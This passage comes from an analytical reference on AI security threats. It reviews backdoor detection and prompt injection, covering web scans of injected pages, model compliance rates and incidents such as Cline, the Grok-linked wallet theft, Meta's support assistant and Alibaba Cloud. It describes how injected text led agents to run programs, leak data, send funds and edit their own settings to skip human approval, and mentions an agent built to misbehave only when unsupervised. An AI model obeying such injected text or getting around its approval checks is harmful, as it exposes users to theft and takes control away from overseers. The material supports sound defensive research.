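- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast and works best on small models, when there are clean ones for comparison. In large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint.
- Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was probably the more successful method in TrojAI's competitions, but it takes far more computing power.

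Neither method works well on large language models, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues describe the traditional methods as obsolete for these models. Researchers have built an agent that misbehaves only when it infers that nobody is supervising it, so an inspector might never see it misbehave.

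Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repository contains 20 backdoored models and that a scanner has an 80% chance of recognising each one. The chance that it misses all 20 is practically zero. If it has only a 5% chance of recognising each one, the chance that it misses all 20 is about 36% (0.95²⁰). The lack of discoveries is therefore fairly good evidence that backdoors are rare in small image classifiers, but much weaker evidence that they are rare in language models.

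Detectors can also raise false alarms, because a weakness they find may not have been planted. TrojAI found that models develop weaknesses of their own by learning shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger.

### Poor transfer, easier alternatives or poor detection?

Real attacks with adversarial patches are rare partly because patches that work on research models often fail on products. If an attacker prints a patch reported to work 89.8% of the time and tries it on an arbitrary car, it probably won't work. Poor transfer is much less of an obstacle for an attacker who can test patches on the target first. Wang and colleagues needed little more than two hours per car model for all their tests, and found two patches that reliably fooled C2. Anyone with access to that model could have done the same. Poor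 transfer can't explain why backdoor attacks are rare, because the attacker chooses the trigger and builds it into the model that the victim will use.

A bigger reason these attacks are rare is that attackers have easier options. A vandal who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can steal it or cover it up, which also works on human drivers. A thief has no obvious way to make money from a missed stop sign, and so has little reason to use a patch even if it costs almost nothing. Similarly, most criminals who tamper with a model in a repository would choose malware over a backdoor. Malware starts working as soon as someone loads the file, but the attacker gains nothing from a backdoor until the victim puts the model to a use worth attacking and the attacker finds a way to show it the trigger.

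This argument is weakest for spy agencies, which may have no easier way to defeat one particular intrusion detector or military vision system. An agency would also keep a backdoor secret for as long as possible, so a lack of public cases is weak evidence about what agencies have done.

Poor detection probably hides some uses of patches as well. If a car misses one stop sign, its driver is likely to blame the car, and a road crew may mistake a patch for graffiti. But unlike backdoors in language models, patches stay visible on the signs, so a large wave of attacks would be hard to miss.

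A low forecast for patches on road signs is reasonable mainly because so few people have anything to gain from them. It should rise if more cars obey signs without a driver's confirmation, or if researchers show that fake signs fool commercial cars as often as the calculations suggest. Forecasts for backdoors should span a wider range, especially for language models, where nobody yet knows how many a thorough search would find.

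## Prompt injection: demonstrations and what web scans found

An attacker can attempt a prompt injection just by writing a sentence where a language model will read it. Adversarial patches and backdoors are harder to attempt, because a patch has to work when printed and in bad light, and a backdoor requires access to a model or its training data. Researchers got prompt injection to work on a commercial product about five months after it was named, and thousands of web pages now contain attempts. Most of these seem to be pranks, or protests by site owners who don't want AI companies to copy their pages.

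### One stream of text

Prompt injection works because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text as one sequence. Developers can put markers around the untrusted text and train the model to ignore commands inside them, but the model learns only a tendency to respect the markers.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for something like a name. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison understates the danger. SQL injection mainly threatens one database, while prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to use. Programmers can also prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from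 data for language models.

Most defences therefore only reduce the chance that an injection succeeds. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that indirect prompt injection isn't "the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". In one of the stronger designs, the agent plans all its actions from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted. Injected text then can't add an action, but it may still change the details of a planned one, and the agent is less able to adapt to what it finds.

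Willison also says that an injection can steal data only if the application reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A chatbot that only summarises public pages has little to leak, but it becomes a target once it is connected to a mailbox.

### From typed overrides to coding agents

In the first demonstrations, the attacker was the user, who typed the override directly. Then in February 2023, Greshake and colleagues placed instructions on a web page and Microsoft's Bing Chat followed them, which meant that one page could affect everyone whose assistant read it.

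The dates in the table come from Brodt and colleagues. The stages are from the five-stage scale at the start of this reference, where stage one is a research setting and stage two is a deployed product.

| Date | Demonstration | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2022 | Users type instructions that override a model's own | One |
| February 2023 | A web page takes over Bing Chat | Two |
| March 2024 | Morris II, an email that makes AI assistants copy it into outgoing mail | One |
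| August 2024 | A message in a public channel makes Slack's assistant leak private ones | Two |
| October 2024 | Instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory make it fetch new orders from the attacker | Two |
| June 2025 | EchoLeak, an email that makes Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data | Two |
| August 2025 | A month of daily reports, mostly on coding agents | Two |

EchoLeak stood out because the victim didn't have to click on anything. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and files. If it retrieved the attacker's email to answer a question, the instructions inside could make it send private data to the attacker. A 2025 paper by Reddy and Gujral calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of this kind, meaning that it targeted a real product, not that criminals used it.

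The daily reports of August 2025 came from Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists the first 15, which covered ten products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Several of the attacks bypassed the requirement that a person approve risky actions. In GitHub Copilot, the injected text made the agent edit its own settings so that it no longer needed approval.

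Rehberger had given the companies 90 or 120 days to fix the problems before he published them, but many hadn't. Willison thought that fixing most of the remaining flaws would have made the tools much less useful. The tricks also kept working for months. One that Rehberger had used against Claude's computer-use feature in October 2024 worked on OpenHands, a different agent, ten months later. Since one person could break this many products, a shortage of working attacks can't explain why criminals used so few.

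### How many of the 36 cases involved real attackers?

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 "studies and real-world incidents" from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that prompt injection has grown into a form of malware, and they divide it into seven steps:

1. getting text into the model's input
2. overcoming the model's refusals
3. exploring what the application can reach
4. surviving into later sessions
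5. taking new orders from the attacker
6. spreading to other systems
7. doing the damage

The paper reports "at least twenty-one" attacks with four or more steps in its abstract but "at least fifteen" in its introduction. Its main table lists 22, of which seven date from 2024 and 15 from 2025 or January 2026, so the introduction's figure matches only the count for 2025 and January 2026. None of the three attacks from 2023 used more than three steps, and none of the 36 attacks overall used more than five.

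These steps measure how elaborate an attack is, not whether a real attacker has used it. Only one of the 36 cases led to a real financial loss. In November 2024, somebody persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Freysa was a public game in which players paid for the chance to do this. Its owners had invited the attack, so it doesn't count as exploitation in the wild. The other 35 cases appear to be researchers' work. If so, none of the 36 involved a hostile attacker.

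The review gives much better evidence about products. Thirty of the 36 rows name a specific product or commercial model, and the rest list something generic, such as "email assistants". Researchers choose what to attack, and journals and blogs favour novelty, so the rise in complexity may partly reflect what researchers now find worth publishing. Still, the targets have become more dangerous. Seven of the 21 most recent cases involved coding assistants, which can run programs and often have access to passwords.

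### A scan of 1.2 billion web addresses

The largest published count of attempts comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines.

The team collected phrases typical of prompt injection and varied their wording to produce 3,963 search terms, which yielded 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the team grouped similar matches and checked them by hand, but accepted every match in an HTTP header (technical information that a server sends before the page itself). The team confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

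In Common Crawl, 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages contained an injection, or about one in 124,000. The team couldn't calculate a rate for Censys or Shodan because it found those pages by searching for the phrases. The true rate is higher, since the search would miss unfamiliar wording and most other languages. It would also tend to miss careful thieves, who have good reason to avoid the best-known phrases.

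There are far fewer independent authors than injections. 54 templates account for 95% of cases. One template, an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase forever, appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 affected hosts, almost always once per host. That looks more like the work of one operator or one piece of shared software than of a thousand people acting independently.

The purposes overlap, so the shares in this table add up to more than 100%.

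| Purpose | Injections | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

Much of the disruption, which Khodayari and colleagues class as offensive, probably comes from site owners who resent scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. The most common template is a request for random numbers, which would spoil a scraper's data but earn the template's writer nothing. About 80% of injections were in content from the site's own operator. Some job advertisements contain instructions for AI systems to include a particular phrase in any application they write, which exposes applicants who used one. Other injections are meant to fool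 employers, including 48 with instructions for screening software to favour a candidate.

A website that tells a scraper to output nonsense counts as an attempt under the definition used here, because the scraper's owner never agreed to it. Anyone who forecast in 2023 that outsiders would attempt prompt injection was therefore right, but this is little evidence about theft. In nine of the 13 attempts to steal data, the attacker asked only for the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model. A forecast therefore needs to specify the attacker's purpose as well as the technique to be useful.

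The team also checked older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive and found that 5,672 already contained an injection in October 2024. Outsiders had therefore begun adding injections to web pages within 20 months of the Bing Chat demonstration, and possibly much sooner.

Khodayari and colleagues conclude from the same archive search that injections last a long time, because 66% of the pages with an archived copy already contained an injection a year earlier. But the search started from pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it missed pages whose owners had already removed theirs. When the team visited live pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone, some because the job advertisement or other listing had closed.

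### How often models complied

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether these injections work. They picked 100 at random, each with different wording, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats:

100 injections × 4 formats × 13 models = 5,200 trials

The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The format made a large difference.

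| What the model received | Followed the injection | Gave no usable answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Most authors hide their injections, for instance in code comments or in white text on a white background. The HTML shows that the text was hidden, which may help a model recognise it as suspicious, but converting the page to plain text removes that clue. Small models given plain text followed 8.0% of injections, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

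The researchers warn that the low rates for HTML and full responses don't prove resistance, because these inputs were often too long for a model to process. Leaving out the failed trials raises the rates only slightly, to about 1.4% and 0.3%. These corrected rates may still be too low, since the small models failed most often on long inputs and were also the easiest to fool.

In six trials, a model output a warning about the injected instruction but followed it anyway. The two closed-source models, one of them GPT-5.4, followed only five injections in 800 trials (0.6%), too few to estimate the rate precisely.

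The earlier calculation of how many visits would pay for a rented injection tool used these rates, but they are at best a rough guide to how often theft would succeed. Nearly all the injections were fixed text aimed at any AI system that read the page, and an attacker who tests different wordings against one chosen product should do better. But a model that will add nonsense to a summary may still refuse to make a payment.

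### Three security companies, three impressions

Google published a scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It also started by searching for typical phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each match, followed by human review. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to influence search results, helpful notes for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI agents away. The few meant to steal data or delete files were crude, and Google thought many of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking.

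Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Its last snapshot dates from February 2026, so six months after Rehberger's August reports, attackers had not copied his prompts onto web pages in significant numbers. They may have used the prompts elsewhere. Only ten of the 36 cases in Brodt and colleagues' table list a web page as a way in, while others rely on emails, shared documents or code repositories, which a web archive mostly doesn't cover.

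The scan's most quoted result is that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple them in a year. But Google gives no totals, and if the counts were small, such as 25 cases rising to 33, the increase could easily be chance. The monthly snapshots also vary in size, from two to three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it corrected for this.

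*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has a very different tone. It describes indirect injection as "actively weaponized" and presents 12 cases from the company's own monitoring data. In the most serious case, a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. This was clearly fraud and took effort, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an advertisement checker in use.

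Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker intended, partly because it can't see which attacks succeed. It therefore rates a hidden comment with instructions for AI systems to delete their database as "critical", even if no system with a database ever reads it. The most common aim in its data, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching live sites for four phrases. The report doesn't show an AI system following any of the ten injections, though it uses the word "weaponized". One page contains an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another an instruction to mention cows repeatedly. A third, which Sewani classes as theft of an API key, also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag". The hidden answer in a hacking contest is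 usually called the flag, so the page may be part of a puzzle.

In at least one more sinister case, a hidden comment contains exact instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 lists the same website, so adding the two reports' totals would count it twice. Sewani also takes the repeated wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition but no evidence of coordination, and people can easily copy a famous phrase. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

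| Source | Where they looked | What they report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl snapshot, plus Censys and Shodan | Every confirmed injection, whatever its purpose |
| Google | Several Common Crawl snapshots | Types of injection, and the growth of malicious ones |
| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data | Selected cases, graded by intended harm |
| Sewani | Live sites containing one of four phrases | Ten selected cases |

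The reports differ in tone largely because they chose examples differently. Google looked for the typical injection, while Unit 42 and Forcepoint picked examples that would worry their customers. The samples also differ, with 37.8% of injections visible on the page in Unit 42's data and fewer than 2% in Khodayari and colleagues' data. Neither approach is wrong, but only a scan with a known number of pages can provide a base rate.

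Later scans have been narrower. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million web responses. Headers from 7,959 sites contained text for AI agents, but Andrews counted only 30 injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues had found 7,887 injections in headers. The lower count isn't good evidence of a decline, because the earlier total includes many copies from the same sites as well as results from Censys and Shodan, and the two scans may have defined an injection differently. A week after Andrews's report, his company, Signals Corps, reported on llms.txt files, which websites use to guide language models. It found two injection attempts among 113,457 sites.

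### Pages are not visits

All these scans count what authors wrote, and none records what AI agents did after reading it. The number of successes depends on visits:

expected successes = agent visits × success rate per visit

The number of injected pages a web scan finds does not measure how often injections succeed. If 50,000 agents a month read one injected page and 0.6% of them follow its instructions, the injection succeeds 300 times a month, but a scan would count it once. The scan would count a thousand injections on pages that no agent ever reads, even though none of them succeeds.

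Most injections appear to be on sites with little traffic. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, and the highest rates on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. Some categories, including job listings and shopping, had raised rates even on some very popular sites. An injection there could influence who gets an interview or what an agent buys, so these sites deserve more attention than their share of injections suggests.

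The scans show that outsiders have attempted prompt injection, which is stage three, and that a few of them wanted money. The earliest dated attempt that was clearly fraudulent is the advertisement for military glasses, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. That was 34 months after the Bing Chat demonstration. Thousands of pages already contained injections of some kind about 14 months before the Unit 42 report. Fraudsters may have started earlier without anyone noticing, so the delay was at most 34 months.

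## Prompt injection attacks that reached victims

Three incidents in 2026 give better evidence of successful attacks than the web scans do. Attackers obtained the credentials that the coding tool Cline used to publish new versions, took roughly $150,000 to $200,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet tied to the chatbot Grok, and got Meta's support assistant to hand over Instagram accounts. They used old or very simple techniques, and in the Cline and Meta cases they misused a power that the agent had gained less than two months earlier.

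### How a bug report reached Cline's release credentials

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where users can report bugs by opening "issues". On 21 December 2025 the developers added an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to read and sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and the issue's title went directly into the agent's prompt. The agent could run commands on the machine that hosted it.

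In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed that a title could therefore make the agent install and run a stranger's program. Khan tried this on a copy of the project, and the agent complied in every test. That success rate is far above those measured for injections on web pages, probably because Cline's setup was public, so Khan or anyone else could reproduce its exact model, prompt and tools and test wordings in private.

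The agent had no access to the credentials for publishing releases, so someone who checked only its own permissions would have thought it fairly safe. Cline's post-mortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem* (2026), explains that the agent could read the code and edit issues but had few other permissions on GitHub. However, it shared a storage area for temporary files with a nightly job that built a test release and did hold the credentials. An intruder who controlled the agent could plant files there, and the nightly job would load them and leak the credentials.

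Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach Cline, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began cancelling credentials, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The next day someone emailed Khan anonymously, saying they held working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced all the credentials and found no unauthorised releases.

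At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving npm credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline withdrew the release about eight hours later. The altered version did not affect Cline's extensions for VS Code and JetBrains code editors, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### When the intruder took the credential

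Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered details of the attack from a public archive of GitHub activity. At 10:51 p.m. Eastern time on 27 January, an account that no longer exists opened an issue with a prompt injection in its title. The intruder closed it five minutes later.

The intruder almost certainly stole the credentials after that moment, though Bargury dates the theft to the moment itself. The agent couldn't reach the credentials directly, and the nightly job wasn't due to run for about another 22 hours. Khan also found suspicious failures in that job between 31 January and 3 February that showed signs of Cacheract, a tool Khan had released to demonstrate this kind of tampering. The theft therefore probably happened between 28 January and 3 February, six to twelve days before Khan's post.

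Cline's quick response on 9 February supports this, because anyone who learned of the flaw from Khan's post had half an hour to use it before Cline removed the agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) is therefore misleading where it states that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" eight days after disclosure. The flaw no longer existed by then, and the intruder needed only the stolen credential.

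The intruder probably learned of the flaw from Khan's tests. Khan had run them on a public copy of the project, where anyone could see the test issues from 2 January, and Bargury found that the attack copied their wording. Cline's users still didn't know about the flaw, but someone watching Khan's activity on GitHub could have found it.

The delay depends on which of these dates starts the clock, and on whether it stops at the injection or at the altered release.

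| Clock starts | Delay to the injection on 27 January | Delay to the altered release on 17 February |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2022: Willison names prompt injection | 40 months | 41 months |
| February 2023: researchers take over Bing Chat through a web page | 35 months | 36 months |
| 21 December 2025: Cline adds the agent | 37 days | 58 days |
| 1 January 2026: Khan reports the flaw privately | 26 days | 47 days |
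| 2 January: Khan's tests become visible | 25 days | 46 days |
| 9 February: Khan publishes the flaw | −13 days | 8 days |

Khan's post got the flaw fixed in half an hour, after private warnings had failed to do so for 39 days. Looking only at the eight days could give the misleading impression that the post gave the attacker the means to attack. Cline could also have prevented the altered release at any time in those eight days by cancelling the right credential. For forecasting, the most informative delay is the 37 days from the agent's arrival, because nobody could have attacked it before then.

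### Was the intruder a researcher?

Bargury is highly confident that the intruder was a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. The same account had also attacked a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, which Bargury describes as an invitation to bug hunters, and it used a callback service common among security testers. The altered release differed from the previous one only by installing OpenClaw, whereas a thief with the same credential could have sent users a program that stole their passwords. The anonymous email to Khan, if it came from the intruder, would also be unusual for a thief.

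The Cline intruder may well have been a bug hunter, but the New Relic evidence is too weak to justify "high confidence". BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that another account attacked the same New Relic repository on 27 January, then opened a malicious code submission at Trivy, a popular security scanner, a month later. Trivy's maintainer thought that the person behind it probably also ran an automated campaign that hit Trivy and several other projects within hours. BoostSecurity believes that the New Relic repository was a training lab, and that at least one malicious attacker practised there. It also names three accounts that attacked the repository on 27 January, none of them the Cline intruder's.

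Sources also disagree about whether the altered release was harmless. Cline called the added software benign, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rated the overall impact low. A blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) stresses that OpenClaw is an agent with full system access, installed without users' consent. Both descriptions are accurate. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had leaked, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. But another attacker could hijack the unwanted agent.

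The figure of 4,000 machines is really an estimate of downloads. The tool normally had about 90,000 downloads a week, so eight hours would bring in roughly

90,000 × 8 ÷ 168 ≈ 4,300

The altered release therefore spread at about the tool's usual rate. Automated systems also download packages, so fewer than 4,000 people may have received it.

Whatever the motive, the intruder broke into Cline's release process and installed software on strangers' computers without permission. The attack therefore reached stage four of the five-stage scale, success against a victim. There is no sign of stage five, repeated use for gain. A forecaster who follows CISA in excluding security research would have to decide whether this attack counts as research, though calling it research seems hard to justify.

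### Three billion tokens from Grok's wallet

The theft from Grok's wallet had a clearer motive. Bankr is a service that trades cryptocurrency on instructions posted in ordinary language on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Nobody at xAI managed Grok's wallet. Bankr says that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, so anyone who could influence what Grok posted could try to spend the money in its wallet.

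CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the theft, which Bankr's bot reported on 4 May. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok replied with a plain-English version that tagged Bankrbot, Bankr's automated account. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent three billion DRB tokens to the attacker. The serious mistake was Bankrbot's acceptance of public text as permission to spend, since decoding a message is ordinary work for a chatbot like Grok.

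The attacker also needed the wallet to have enough privileges. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first sent the wallet a membership NFT, a unique digital token that unlocked Bankr's full transfer tools. CryptoSlate is more cautious and treats the NFT as only part of the explanation. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies to stop one AI system from injecting commands into another, but Bankr's developer said this protection was lost when the agent was rewritten.

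Nobody disputes the number of tokens, because the transfer is on a public blockchain. Estimates of their value differ:

- CryptoSlate puts it at $155,000 to $200,000.
- BeInCrypto gives roughly $150,000 in one place and nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer in another.
- OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives $150,000 to $200,000.

The attacker sold the tokens quickly. A sale that large can push down the price, so the proceeds may have been lower than any of these figures.

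Bankr's developer said 80% of the funds came back. By the estimates above, the remaining 20% was worth about $30,000 to $40,000. Some reports call this remainder an informal bug bounty, but a group representing DRB holders called the whole affair theft. The group said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026) also reports that the money came back only after the community had identified the attacker.

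If that is right, the case is partial evidence against the idea that cryptocurrency makes theft through AI agents easy. No bank could reverse the payment, but anyone could see where the tokens went, and the thief gave up most of them. In the decision rule from earlier, G fell by four-fifths, but only because the attacker failed to stay anonymous.

The evidence for the main facts of this case is strong. The blockchain records the transfer, and Bankr attributes it to prompt injection. The attacker's original message is no longer public, so its exact wording and any other tricks it used are uncertain.

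### Earlier thefts from AI-run wallets

In March 2025 an attacker took about 55 ETH, worth some $100,000, from a wallet belonging to AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the attacker used malicious prompts, but quotes the agent's maintainer as saying the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation".

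These statements are compatible if the attacker broke into the dashboard the maintainer used to give the agent orders, as OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) also describes. In that case, the malicious prompts arrived through the channel meant for legitimate orders, and even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have helped. The AIXBT theft belongs with ordinary break-ins, and the earlier Freysa payout was part of a public game.

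The Bankrbot theft is therefore the earliest case here in which someone clearly used prompt injection to take money from a wallet whose operator had not invited attacks. It happened 39 months after the Bing Chat demonstration, although few AI agents could make payments for much of that time.

### Instagram accounts for the asking

The attack with the most victims also required the least skill. Meta began giving Facebook and Instagram users an AI support assistant in March 2026. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, attackers asked the assistant to change the email addresses on other people's Instagram accounts, and it did so without checking who they were. The attackers could then reset the passwords and lock out the owners.

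All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do* reports that 20,225 accounts were hijacked between 17 April and 31 May, or about 450 a day. This count comes from a consumer website, and the method is much better documented. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for the attack were spreading on Telegram on 31 May and that attackers had put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Meta disabled the tool, but The Next Web reported further hijackings a day after the company declared the problem solved.

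Whether this was prompt injection is debatable. By a broad definition it was, because attackers typed text that made a language model do what they wanted. But they do not seem to have needed to override any instructions, and a web form with the same missing identity check would have been just as easy to abuse. A forecast about prompt injection should therefore specify whether it includes cases in which the attacker makes a request without overriding the model's instructions.

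This attack is the best candidate for stage five on the five-stage scale, since attackers used the same method on thousands of accounts. Some attackers wanted publicity for a cause, and the available reports don't show how many made money. The first reported use came 17 to 47 days after Meta released the assistant, depending on the release date in March.

### Text aimed at malware scanners

Attackers have also tried to stop AI systems from analysing malware. The security company ESET found that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, had placed a request for help with a nuclear weapon in a comment inside a malicious script. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that the target was in Ukraine. The computer running the script ignores the comment, but according to ESET, an AI system analysing the script might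 refuse to continue because of the request and never examine the malware below it.

The text exploits the model's safety training instead of giving the scanner a command. That training is useful in a chatbot but a weakness in a scanner that has to read hostile material. Criminals had used the same idea in June 2026 by putting fake weapons instructions into malicious Python packages. UAC-0099 may have copied them or arrived at the idea independently.

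Neither case shows that a scanner missed anything. The security company Socket said that the June text could work against weak systems that pass the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. That chance of success may be enough for attackers, because adding a sentence to malware takes almost no work, so F and c in the decision rule are close to zero. The main risk for the attacker is that a simple filter could flag the file by searching for the request for a nuclear weapon.

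### A cloud company's questions for its customers' agents

One unusual case involved no criminals. In early December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, which customers use to manage rented computers, had begun returning strange errors. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the errors contained text asking AI agents to send back their user's login name and email address, the address of the project's code and their own operating instructions.

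The developer traced the responses to a server with a valid Alibaba Cloud certificate and found that it sent them only when a request included the tool's exact identifier. Another forum user couldn't reproduce them, but the company then admitted sending such prompts. It described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. It blamed an unusually high rate of requests, which doesn't explain why the developer could trigger the text with a single request.

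The developer's agent sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. The incident still counts as an attempt by outsiders because the agents' owners had not agreed to hand over this information. Filters that distrust unknown web pages would help little here, since an agent managing cloud computers has to read the provider's error messages.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Way in | What the AI system could do | Loss | Attacker | Evidence |
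| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | Operator's dashboard | Send cryptocurrency | About $100,000 | Unknown | Good for the loss, but probably not prompt injection |
| Cline, January–February 2026 | Title of a bug report | Run commands and, indirectly, reach release credentials | About 4,000 downloads of an altered release | Unknown, possibly a bug hunter | Strong: archived activity and the company's post-mortem |
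| Meta's assistant, April–May 2026 | Requests in a support chat | Change an account's email address | 20,225 accounts reported | Account hijackers, some pro-Iranian | Strong for the method, thin for the count |
| Bankrbot, May 2026 | Public reply by Grok | Send cryptocurrency | $150,000–$200,000, about 80% returned | Individual thief | Strong, though the original message is gone |
| Python packages, June 2026 | Text in malicious code | Analyse code | None shown | Criminals | Strong for the attempt, none for success |
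| UAC-0099, reported September 2026 | Comment in a malicious script | Analyse code | None shown | Russia-aligned group | Strong for the attempt, none for success |
| Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | Error messages from an official tool | Manage cloud services and read local settings | None shown | Service provider | Admitted by the company, with no sign that it received data |

The table leaves out attempts found on ordinary web pages that have no known victim, such as the payment traps Mascellino described. It is also biased towards attacks that victims would notice. Cline's users could see an unexpected program, Instagram users lost their accounts, and anyone could look up the Bankrbot transfer. A user might never find out that an email assistant had forwarded a confidential file to a thief.

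### New techniques or new powers?

If new techniques led to attacks, victims should appear soon after researchers publish one, whereas if agents gaining power led to attacks, victims should appear soon after an agent becomes able to do something valuable when a stranger tells it to.

The three cases with victims fit the second explanation better. Researchers had shown 35 months before the Cline attack that an AI system would obey instructions planted in text it was reading, but Cline's agent was only 37 days old when it was attacked. The attackers on Instagram needed an assistant that could change email addresses, but no technique. The Bankrbot attacker encoded a message, which was already a common way around filters, and apparently gave the wallet the privileges it lacked as a gift.

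The repairs support the same conclusion. Cline removed its agent, Meta switched off its tool, and Bankr blocked commands from Grok's account. Each company took away a power or restricted who could use it, and none relied on a model that was better at recognising hostile text. Bankr's case also allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Its agent ignored Grok before it was rewritten but not afterwards, and the theft followed the rewrite. The comparison would be stronger if Bankr had given the date of the rewrite.

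Cline, though, added its agent in December 2025, at about the same time as two other changes. On 20 November GitHub changed how it clears the shared storage, which made the tampering much faster, and in December Khan updated Cacheract to take advantage of this. Both Khan and Snyk stress that the attack combined known weaknesses, but one of the steps had only just become practical. Without the agent, this intruder would have needed another way in, and the attack might have been too slow or awkward to bother with if GitHub hadn't made its change.

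A bigger problem is that all three agents were chosen because somebody attacked them. Suppose that 1,000 projects each gave an agent powers like Cline's, and that attackers hit two of them, after 20 and 50 days. The average delay for the victims would be 35 days, but only 0.2% of the projects would have been attacked. Nobody has published a count of comparable agents, so the cases are some evidence of how soon an attack may come if one comes at all, but very little evidence of how likely one is. The delays are also short partly because the products are too new for long delays to have occurred.

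The malware scanners don't fit the explanation neatly either. An attacker can gain by making a scanner stop reading, even if the scanner can't spend money or run commands. How much the attacker gains depends on how many defenders rely on the scanner's verdict. For forecasting, it is more useful to ask what an attacker would gain if an agent did the wrong thing, or did nothing, than to ask what the agent can do.

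## How AI tools change attackers' speed and cost

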